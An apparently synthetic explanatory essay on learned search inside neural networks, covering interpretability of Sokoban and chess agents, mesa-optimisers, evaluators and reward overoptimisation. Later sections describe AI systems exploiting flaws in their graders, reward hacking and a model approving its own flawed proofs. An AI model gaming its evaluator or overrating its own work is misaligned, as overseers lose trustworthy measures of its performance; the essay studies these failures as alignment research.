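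Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on running time to discourage inner search, so the disagreement is about which pressure is stronger in practice. Vendrov concedes that search may do better in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. His conclusion also covers only selection, so gradient descent could still produce a controller that pursues a goal as a thermostat does.

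In the comments, Wentworth replies that Vendrov has argued only against brute-force search. Wentworth uses "search" more broadly, to include gradient descent, and says it needn't consist of evaluating particular candidates. Vendrov answers that gradient descent and A* typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, while people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen. Much of this disagreement is about what "search" means, and Vendrov's narrower sense is the relevant one for the claim that intelligence requires generating and scoring candidates.

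Another commenter asks why a network has to use either pure search or none, when it could learn many rules of thumb and use them to guide a brief search. Vendrov agrees that there is a continuum and that networks may already do this. But if a brief search only slightly improves an excellent first guess, he would attribute most of the result to whatever produced the guess.

A further objection is that critics of search should describe a system that is nearly as capable as a person but doesn't search. Vendrov suggests AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which he calls superhuman and thinks very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. "Superhuman" overstates its skill, since DeepMind reported in 2019 that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked players, not all of them. But it is a good example in that, by DeepMind's count, it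 has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so it couldn't score them all one by one as Ruoss and colleagues' chess player does. It chooses an action piece by piece, such as what to do, with which units and where, from probabilities that its network learned first from human games and then from playing against versions of itself. Vendrov bases his judgement on this design, though, and not on an examination of the network. The network carries a memory from one step to the next, so if it had learned to compare options internally, it could do so over more time than a single evaluation allows.

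## What has been found inside networks that learned to plan

Researchers examine a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find out whether it compares options internally. They have made the most progress with a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A Sokoban player with no planner built in

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels for this research have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area.

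Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network, called DRC, keeps its memory in a grid that matches the board. In the version most later work uses, three layers update this memory in turn, and the full sequence runs three times before each move. The network learned only from rewards and, after a billion training steps, solved 99 percent of test levels. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved 84, 57 and 56 percent.

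Guez and colleagues used a network's behaviour, rather than its mechanism, to judge whether it was planning. They questioned whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should fail to count as planning. They looked for networks that could cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to think. Their results therefore support describing the network as if it compared options, but leave open whether it does.

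Thinking time is the most suggestive of the three. Showing a DRC network the opening position ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7 percent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training, then grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones. A workshop version, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, adds that the network often makes redundant moves at the start of a level, and makes fewer of them when given extra computation. The network seems to use these moves to gain time while it works on a solution. But many calculations improve with more steps. The program that found the van's correction by following a slope also got closer to the answer with each step, though it had no alternatives to compare.

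### Reading a plan off the network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent doesn't need an explicit world model to make these predictions.

To look for plans, the researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own steps. The simplest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square and had 160 adjustable weights, too few to solve the level themselves. They did far better than probes given the raw board, so the network's memory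 already contained the forecasts. Drawn as arrows on the board, these forecasts tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses its plans by changing them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Making these changes in the final layer sent the agent the long way in 98.8 percent of cases. In levels where a box had the two routes, the change succeeded in 80.6 percent. Patterns from randomly initialised probes succeeded in only 27.8 and 4.1 percent respectively, so the agent does act on these plans.

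The evidence that the agent evaluates these routes is thinner. In some levels, the arrows first trace an appealing but impossible route, which a longer one then replaces. When the agent has to stand still for five steps, the arrows also become better predictions of what it will do. Bush and colleagues infer from pictures like these that the agent works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, extending several routes at once. They describe this part of their evidence as qualitative. A route could disappear for reasons other than evaluation, and finding the reason requires knowing what in the network removes it.

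### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the process through the weights of another DRC network. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers could read many of these channels without a probe. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high number for a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

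Fifty-nine of the channels, called *path channels*, hold the future movements of the boxes, the agent or both. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, which helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what they remembered from the previous step but let them respond to the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. There are more than 37 path channels, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

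The network builds a path in four ways, which overlap in time:

- *Starting.* Weights that respond to the board put positive activation next to boxes and targets.
- *Extending.* *Plan-extension kernels* lengthen the path. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Some of these kernels carry activation forward from a box and others carry it backward from a target, one square at a time. Kernels for turning corners are weaker than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
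- *Pruning.* Obstacles produce negative activation. Kernels that extend paths in the opposite direction carry it back along the path, which weakens the squares leading to the obstacle and lets another path grow.
- *Choosing.* If two paths need to push the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions inhibit each other. The stronger activation soon suppresses the weaker one. Engineers call this arrangement *winner-takes-all*.

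The kernels contain part of a world model, although nobody supplied one. They encode where a box moves when pushed, and the negative activation stops most paths from passing through walls.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate the pruning on a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backward from the target reaches a junction and continues straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turns at one wall and runs into another. Negative activation travels back to the junction. The path then takes the other branch and meets the path growing forward from the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

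Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this change at points in 512 levels where negative activation had appeared next to a path that then quickly weakened. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 percent in the channels for nearby moves. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activation in the nearby-move channels, including choosing between directions. This is much better evidence of evaluation than a disappearing arrow, because it identifies what makes the network reject a path and shows that the path often survives without the negative activation.

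### One number for a move and its value

A high activation in a path channel records a planned push and helps keep it in the plan, because the winner-takes-all connections favour the higher activation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to Q values, which are estimates of future reward. Targets raise the activations, obstacles lower them, and both effects spread along the path. The same activations store the plan and act somewhat like its value, so the network doesn't keep a list of routes in one place and their scores in another.

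These numbers do not accurately predict reward, however. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, so a route with six extra steps should be worth 0.6 points less, but the activations don't reflect this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the paths spread at a limited speed. If each end of a route grows by one square per round, a route of 7 squares joins up in the fourth round and a route of 13 squares in the seventh, by which time the short route is already suppressing the long one.

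Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the longer route a head start. They loaded the network's memory with a route of length 13 and another of length 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter one.

The network has an output, called the critic, that predicts the total reward from the current position. During training, this prediction reduces noise in the learning signal. The agent doesn't use it to select moves, so removing that output after training wouldn't change how the agent plays. Any evaluation that guides its moves must therefore happen elsewhere in the network.

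### Testing the claim of a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues say the DRC network is an agentic mesa-optimiser (a trained network that pursues an objective by searching internally), and that their work settles whether such networks exist. An earlier post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, also called the network a mesa-optimiser, citing its improvement with thinking time. The newer evidence is much stronger because it shows the network extending some paths and eliminating others. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for this is weaker, because the network represents the targets explicitly but its preference for short routes exists only in how quickly paths spread.

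The DRC network would fail the exchange test for which route boxes should take, but would probably pass it for where they should go. Suppose a new version of the game rewards routes with many turns. In A*, a programmer could keep the map and change the cost of each step, with some bookkeeping for the direction of travel. The DRC network favors straight routes because its kernels for going straight are stronger than its kernels for turning, so changing this means changing the weights that generate the paths. Replacing the targets would probably be easier. If another kind of tile produced the activation that targets now produce, the same kernels should build paths to it.

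For the damage test, three changes to the network are informative:

| Change | What stopped working | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the connections between "push down" and "push right" | Choosing between two equally good routes | Building both routes |
| Making activation at obstacles positive | Pruning blocked paths | Extending paths, even through walls |
| Multiplying the memory weights by 1.4 on a 40 × 40 level | Backtracking out of a loop | Keeping a path active over long distances |

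The first two changes show that the network can still generate paths after losing some of its ability to evaluate them. For the two abilities to be separable, the network must also be able to evaluate paths when generation stops or changes. This is hard to achieve because the network uses the same kernels to extend paths and to prune them. Weakening the kernels would weaken both, and the last change shows that strengthening them too much also disrupts pruning. Strengthening them by only 20 percent let the network solve one kind of zigzag level up to 25 × 25 squares, where it had previously failed above 15 × 15.

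Proposing and evaluating therefore both occur in this network, but they are only partly separable. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four more DRC networks with different random starting weights, but they caution that other designs may learn something different. The DRC's memory is laid out like the board, which suits a method that spreads from square to square. They still can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

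A later experiment, reported in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), supports the idea that the network needs many steps in sequence. With a small computing budget, the best Sokoban agent with memory used four layers and outscored the best agent without memory, which used eight. With a large budget, agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers. Both results would be expected if paths grow one square at a time, since a network can carry out the steps in successive layers or, if it has memory, over successive moves.

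### Lookahead in a chess network

The version of Leela's network that researchers have studied most receives only the current chess position and has no memory between moves, so any lookahead has to happen in one pass through its 15 layers. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it learned by imitating tree searches.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, narrowed 900,000 puzzles to the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't, since these seemed most likely to require lookahead. They used *activation patching*, which tests whether part of a network holds information the network needs. They made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network's calculation for the original position. If the network became less confident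 in the correct move, the original activations for that square had held relevant information.

The third move, counting each player's turn as one move, is the player's own follow-up to the opponent's reply. The square where it lands was unusually important. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to take a 50 percent probability down to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle would on average have taken it down only to 37 percent. That comparison excludes the first move's landing square and the square that had been changed.

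They also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect large enough to lower a 50 percent probability of the correct move to 18 percent or less. A probe identified the landing square of the third move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent in an untrained network.

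A future move therefore affects the network's choice of the current one, at least in these puzzles. The selection favoured sacrifices, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so the puzzles aren't typical positions. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for evidence that a network compares moves by their consequences, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the activations at the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. Each first move's probability therefore seems to depend partly on what would follow it, as it should if the network is comparing the two lines.

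The network's move probabilities have to sum to one, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves automatically helps the other. This effect therefore doesn't show that the network makes an elaborate comparison. It could rate each move separately, with some lookahead, and compare them only at its final step. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network reasons in parallel, in a way that fits the design of its policy output. That is consistent with rating moves side by side, without growing a tree as Monte Carlo tree search does.

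Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified also helps with these later moves when the landing squares follow a similar pattern. This component matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another matters more in other positions. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

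The network doesn't always play a good move even when it finds one. Sandmann and colleagues collected failures from this network and attribute them to learned preferences for certain moves, which override its lookahead. Hubinger and colleagues' guess that a strong chess network would have to learn something like a tree search therefore remains unconfirmed.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to continue a rhyming poem whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, it wrote a different line ending in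 "habit".

The model had therefore represented two candidate words before committing to either, and the ending it chose shaped the words leading up to it. It wasn't shown to have represented complete lines, or to have predicted how each line would turn out and preferred the better one. Both words rhyme, and the model may have chosen one because it was more strongly associated with the carrot in the first line.

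Follow-up work in 2026 used open models, which anyone can examine. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in the Qwen3 family and argue that this ability appears as models get larger. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) also replicated Anthropic's result, and describes what it found as an early, irrevocable commitment. If the commitment is irrevocable, any evaluation that affects the choice has to happen before it.

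Such planning is also easy to miss, so failing to find it in a language model is weak evidence that it isn't there. The same paper found that methods based on the running total of activations passed between layers worked for recalling facts but failed for planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test of the rhyming result, found a mechanism it had missed when one experiment was rerun after a reviewer asked whether it had enough statistical power.

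### Whether search is definite enough to look for

It may be hard to define what counts as search inside a network, because search methods have so little in common. Generate-and-test discards options, gradient descent modifies a single option, and binary search starts with every option and repeatedly eliminates half, like looking up a word by opening a dictionary near the middle of the remaining pages each time. A definition that covers all three would have to include any process that keeps revising a set of options until it settles on an action. That is too broad for a researcher to know what to look for, but a narrower definition could exclude the method a network has learned.

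Any search also has to fit within the network's fixed number of steps, so the network may only approximate one with rules of thumb, which makes it harder to tell heuristics from search. Finding a search also might not reveal a goal that one could read or replace. For example, the Sokoban network's preference for short routes comes from the speed of a process, not from a stored score.

It may be more practical to look for component steps such as generating, eliminating and selecting than to decide what to call the whole process. Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments on walls and rival paths are informative whichever name is used. For Leela, the same approach gives good evidence that future moves affect the present one, and some evidence that the network rates more than one line. The Leela experiments don't show the network dropping a line because it turned out badly.

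Lookahead alone doesn't show that a network generates candidate actions or scores them. A courier who always takes the main road may move into the left lane early because she expects to turn left at the third junction. Her prediction affects what she does now, but she has only one route in mind and isn't judging whether it is good. To show that she was evaluating the route, one would have to find something on the main road that would make her give it up if she foresaw it.

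## Adding a separate evaluator: what it improves and how it is exploited

Engineers usually add a separate evaluator to a network because judging an answer is often easier than finding it. With a separate evaluator, they don't have to look for an evaluator among the network's activations.

### Judging and finding

A Sudoku puzzle with 30 digits filled in has 51 empty squares, and there are about 4.6 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that the original digits are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. A good solver tries very few of the possible grids, but with every known method, the work of solving grows faster than the work of checking as grids get larger. Most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this.

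Confirming that a chess move is the best one available can be as hard as finding it, because both require knowing how good the alternatives are. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so anyone who can judge a single move perfectly can find the best one with at most about 35 times as much work, by judging them all. Sudoku has far too many candidate solutions for this. A separate evaluator saves the most work when there are too many candidates to list and each is easy to check.

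The Sudoku check also applies the exact objective, so no wrong grid can pass. For most tasks nobody can write such a check, so the evaluator has to be an estimate and sometimes accepts bad answers.

### Many answers and one judge

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tried best-of-n sampling on school-level arithmetic problems in 2021. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. For a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

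Results improved up to about 400 samples and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large enough set of samples contains wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the evaluator. If a model solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts and the check is perfect, then ten attempts include a correct answer 65 percent of the time, and fifty do so 99.5 percent of the time. Now suppose the check accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until an answer passes. The accepted answer is then correct with probability

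0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69 percent

and further sampling can't raise this. On a harder problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the figure drops to 17 percent. The same evaluator is therefore much less useful on hard problems, even though it makes no more mistakes per answer.

In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how often repeated sampling produces a correct solution. On a set of real software repairs that come with tests, an open model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt, and 250 attempts included a solution for 56 percent. On mathematics problems, 10,000 attempts included a correct answer more than 95 percent of the time. But without an automatic check, the correct answer still has to be picked out, and both majority voting and learned evaluators stopped improving after several hundred samples, failing to select correct answers that the model had generated.

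### Language models with exact plan checkers

Exact checkers exist for some planning problems. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes a plan and separate critics examine it. The strict critics are programs that use a formal description of the problem to check that each action is possible and that the plan reaches the goal. The system reports any faults to the language model, which writes another plan. It releases a plan only when every strict critic accepts it, so a released plan is correct if the formal description is correct, even if the language model is unreliable.

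With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of problems about stacking blocks and 70 percent of problems about moving packages between cities. When the researchers gave the block-stacking actions meaningless names, it solved only about 10 percent. The checker was just as good in that version, but GPT-4 rarely proposed anything worth accepting.

Related experiments by Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Kambhampati compared an exact checker with a model that judged its own answers. GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. About 16 percent of its first answers were correct. When GPT-4 also criticised and revised its answers, only about 2 percent were correct, largely because it rejected correct colourings and replaced them. With an exact checker instead, nearly 40 percent were correct. Most of this benefit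 remained when the system asked GPT-4 again without explaining what was wrong, which is in effect generate-and-test with a language model as the generator. The improvement therefore came more from rejecting bad answers than from giving advice.

However, an exact checker of plans can reject any number of bad plans without establishing that no good one exists, just as the program that counts through whole numbers can never show that an equation has no whole-number solution.

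### A world model that ranks plans

A robot with a camera usually has no formal description of its surroundings, so its evaluator has to be learned. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) used a learned world model to evaluate plans. In its main test, AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a place shown in a picture. A plan scores well if the world model predicts that the robot will end up close to that place.

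An earlier planner, H-JEPA, started from random plans and improved them with up to 90 steps of gradient search through its world model. Liu and colleagues kept that world model and trained a proposer on the same recordings as the world model. They treated the state reached in each recorded stretch of movement as if it had been the goal, so the proposer could learn which actions lead from one state to another without anyone scoring them. When planning, the proposer samples 100 or 200 plans at each of three time scales, and the world model picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

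| Method | Mazes solved | Computation per episode (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposed plan, no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposed plans | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Fewer proposals, each improved in five small steps, then the best | 89.1% | 5.11 |

Comparing plans made a large difference here, but not in every task. When the task was moving cubes with a robot arm or walking between rooms, a single proposal already succeeded every time, so comparing several could not raise the success rate. With one of the two world-model designs for the cubes, adding the small improvement steps and using fewer proposals reduced the success rate from 100 to 92 percent.

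The AntMaze results also show why long gradient search did poorly. Liu and colleagues carried out plans in the simulator after different numbers of steps and measured how far from the goal the robot really ended up. This error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then hardly changed, and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Their explanation starts from writing the predicted cost of a plan *a* as

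C<sub>pred</sub>(a) = C<sub>true</sub>(a) − ε(a)

where ε is how much too optimistic the prediction is. A change to the plan can reduce the predicted cost by reducing the true cost or by increasing ε, and gradient search has no way to tell which it is doing. Choosing among finished plans is less vulnerable, since a mistake that affects all of them equally doesn't alter their order.

To test this, Liu and colleagues returned the simulated robot to the same starting state again and again and carried out eight plans from each of three sources:

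| Source of the plans | How often the world model picked the best of eight | Real error of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements | 27% | 30.1 |
| Trained proposer | 22% | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5 percent of the time, so the world model was useless for comparing plans that gradient search had already tailored to it. It was best at comparing recorded movements, but these were not chosen for the current goal, and even the best of them was often poor. The proposer's plans offered a better combination of quality and ease of comparison by the world model.

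The proposer and evaluator in this system are separable in the sense that they are different networks and Liu and colleagues could add one without changing the other. But the evaluator's accuracy depends on where the candidates come from, as it did when Hamrick and colleagues changed MuZero's search.

### Proposing and checking in one stream

Reasoning models can propose, check and revise answers without a second network. Before answering, they write out long working in which they may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. One example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. It was trained with rewards for correct final answers, which a simple program could check, and for following the required layout. During training, its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, while its working grew longer and included more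 rechecking.

R1-Zero had an outside evaluator only during training. When it solves a new problem, the same network writes both the proposals and the criticism. Because each affects what the network writes next, researchers can't simply switch off one and leave the other running.

Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts still raised the score from 71.0 to 86.7 percent. This works without a separate evaluator because wrong attempts tend to give different answers, so the most common answer is usually correct.

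Results from 2025 suggest that a separate evaluation helps most when a model checks a long argument. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing system, describes a model that tended to approve its own proofs when it wrote and assessed them in one go, even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The developers then used the verifier in training to reward honest self-assessment, so it served partly to improve the model's evaluation of its own work.

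A network can usefully evaluate its own output. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro write solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, check them for errors under separate instructions, and revise them. A solution had to pass the check several times in a row. The procedure solved five of the six problems, whereas choosing the best of 32 ordinary attempts by the same model had earned about 32 percent of the marks. The procedure also used much more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating generation from evaluation.

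Adding critics doesn't automatically help. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a formal description that the models couldn't see. When the models had to submit a whole plan at once, the best combination of model and instructions solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks. Methods that added critique, revision or search used 5 to 22 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as asking for a plan directly, with no clear gain. When the models acted step by step, neither a critic nor a memory for lessons from earlier failures improved on a plain loop of reasoning and acting.

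The set includes ten tasks with no solution, and the systems identified them as unsolvable in fewer than 10 percent of runs. The four models tested include Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is old and small, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do. The critics in these agents also lacked the formal description that made the exact checkers in LLM-Modulo reliable. A critic probably adds little if it has no better information than the proposer and examines the plan in the same way.

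### The optimiser's curse

Even an evaluator with no systematic bias tends to overrate the candidate it picks. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overestimated it, and usually both contribute.

Suppose the true values of candidates follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the values, and each candidate's score is its value plus its error. The largest of ten draws from this distribution averages 1.54. Scores are more spread out than values by a factor of √2, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. Because values and errors have the same distribution, on average half of the winning score is value and half is error, so the winner's expected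 true value is 1.09.

With 100 candidates, the expected score is 3.55 and the expected true value is 1.77. The disappointment has grown from 1.09 to 1.77, but the true value has grown too, so considering more candidates was still worthwhile. Halving every score corrects for the disappointment if all plans have the usual errors, but when errors vary in size, the correction can also change which plan wins. A plan that scores 3 with the usual errors has an expected true value of 1.5, while one that scores 4 has an expected true value of 0.8 if the errors for plans of its kind have a standard deviation of 2.

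This remedy requires knowing how large the errors are, and it fails if the evaluator has a serious flaw that nobody knows about. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is worth 0, but the evaluator gives it a score of 10. Whenever the pool includes such a candidate, it is almost certainly selected.

| Candidates considered | Expected true value of the winner, without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
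| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Generating and scoring more candidates improves results at first and then makes them worse, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment. Someone who tested this evaluator on ten candidates at a time would hardly notice the flaw.

### Training the proposer on the evaluator's scores

Best-of-n sampling finds a plan that exploits the evaluator only if the proposer happens to produce one. Training the proposer on the evaluator's scores makes such plans more common, because it raises the probability of whatever scored well.

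Suppose training multiplies the probability of each candidate by e raised to the power of its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This is the exact result of one standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a penalty keeps the trained proposer close to the original. Before rescaling, the probability of the worthless plans grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and that of ordinary plans by an average factor of 2.7, so the worthless plans go from 0.1 percent of proposals to 89 percent. The average value of ordinary plans rises from 0 to 1, but a single proposal is now worth only 0.11 on average, compared with 1.08 for the best of ten from the untrained proposer.

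Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this with language models in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large trained evaluator as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller evaluators to imitate its judgements, then trained a language model to get high scores from one of the smaller ones. The scores from the small evaluator kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and fell. Larger imitations allowed more improvement before the decline. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula

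R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and α and β depend on the evaluator. The first term is the improvement, and the second gradually outweighs it.

They found a similar rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, but sampling changes the choice of answers much more slowly than training does. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples and only 5.9 for a thousand. Training isn't slowed in this way, because each round starts where the previous one ended. The experiment is limited because its gold standard was itself a model, so it measured how far an imitation drifts from that model, not how far either drifts from what people want.

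DeepSeek's developers said they did not use a learned evaluator to train R1-Zero because of this kind of exploitation. Liu and colleagues' proposer also avoids this exploitation because it learned from recorded movements, not from the world model's scores. The small steps that then improve each plan do use those scores, but a penalty keeps the plan close to the original proposal. On one AntMaze world model, success rose from 84.0 percent with no such steps to 94.7 percent with two, then fell to 90.7 percent with twenty.

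### When the score becomes the aim

Some alignment researchers conclude that a highly capable AI should not be an actor whose only aim is a high score from a grader. Suppose a delivery company builds such a system, with a grader that estimates how many parcels each plan will deliver. An ordinary plan would deliver 90 parcels, but some strange plan would lead the grader to wrongly estimate 10,000. The actor chooses the strange plan, which is correct by its own standard because it aims for a high estimate rather than for deliveries.

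The actor can exploit the grader without tampering with any equipment. Whether the grader is a formula applied to plans in advance or a prediction of what a wise person would say after years of thought, the actor searches for the plan that scores highest. Among an enormous number of plans, there is very likely one that would mislead even the wise person.

According to this argument, a simpler goal doesn't help much, because even a grader for delivering one parcel has to correctly score every plan the actor might produce. Making the grader more intelligent doesn't solve the problem either if the actor becomes more intelligent too. The advantage of judging plans over finding them can disappear when the actor uses information about how the grader works to design plans that exploit its weaknesses. Even if the grader catches every trick, the system still uses effort both to look for tricks and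 to defend against them.

The same researchers object to choosing the highest-scoring plan out of all possible plans, because this guarantees that the evaluator will score the most misleading one. They don't object to using an evaluator in training, since a system rewarded for delivering parcels may come to care about parcels and not about rewards.

One proposed alternative to a separate evaluator is for a system's values to influence which plans it thinks of. For example, when a courier who cares about her customers remembers that one of them is deaf, she thinks of sending a message instead of ringing the bell. If she notices that dangerous shortcuts look attractive when she is tired, she leaves the planning until morning. She has no reason to look for a plan that would fool her into believing she had delivered everything, because she can foresee that it would leave the parcels in the van.

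On this view, imperfect values need not lead to disaster. A courier who cares slightly too much about punctuality still delivers parcels. Small errors in a standard matter far more when a system is searching for ways to exploit them.

The alternative still generates and scores options, though. In one sketch of how such a system might plan, it starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts the first that it predicts will lead to more of what it values. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The objection is to making a high score the purpose of the process and to searching so widely that the score stops being reliable.

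### Replies to the argument

One reply is that even if a system considers only a few plans, we still have to explain how it generated them. A capable system's three ideas are better than three random ones, so something must have selected strongly for good ideas.

With the normal distributions from earlier, suppose training has made each of the three proposals score as high with the evaluator as the best of a thousand random plans. Each then has an expected score of 4.58, half of which is error, even though the system compares only three plans. If training had instead selected the proposals by their real results, each would have an expected true value of 3.24, and the evaluator would be equally likely to overrate or underrate them. A short list is therefore safe only if the process that produced it didn't favour the evaluator's mistakes.

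Selecting by real results is also difficult, because somebody has to recognise them. If the company rewards its system for photographs of parcels on doorsteps, the system may come to value the photographs. A fair comparison therefore has to weigh the risk that a system fools its grader against the risk that training gives it slightly wrong values. People who argue against graders mostly assume that the values have turned out well. They answer that values only need to be roughly right, but valuing photographs instead of deliveries isn't a small error.

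The same reply argues that a grader only has to withstand the plans the actor can find, not every possible plan, and that it may be able to examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. I think this is a good point about systems whose actor is no more capable than the grader, but it is less reassuring once the actor becomes more capable.

A more practical objection is that planning is too useful to give up. If searching for high-scoring plans makes systems more capable, people will build systems that do it rather than safer ones that perform worse, so researchers would do better to make such planning safe. Proponents of the alternative say they don't want to give up planning, only unlimited search against an unreliable score, which they consider wasteful as well as dangerous. Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that it is wasteful, since 90 steps of search used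 about 26 times as much computation as proposals with five small steps and solved fewer mazes. In games such as Go, however, much longer searches continue to improve play. How much search is useful seems to depend on how reliable the scores are, so the objection would be strongest for tasks with exact checks, where exploitation is also least likely.

A third group of critics thinks the conflict now occurs inside the agent. Whatever makes one idea feel better than another already acts as a grader, and the agent's understanding of "delivered" may differ from its designer's. The agent might then leave all the parcels at one address, redefine the customers, and regard this as a clever way of delivering them. To the designer, this looks exactly like an actor exploiting a flaw in a grader. These critics conclude that the argument works against graders that are simple and never change, but that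 a grader made of a very large number of learned patterns could lose some of them and still work, just as values are supposed to.

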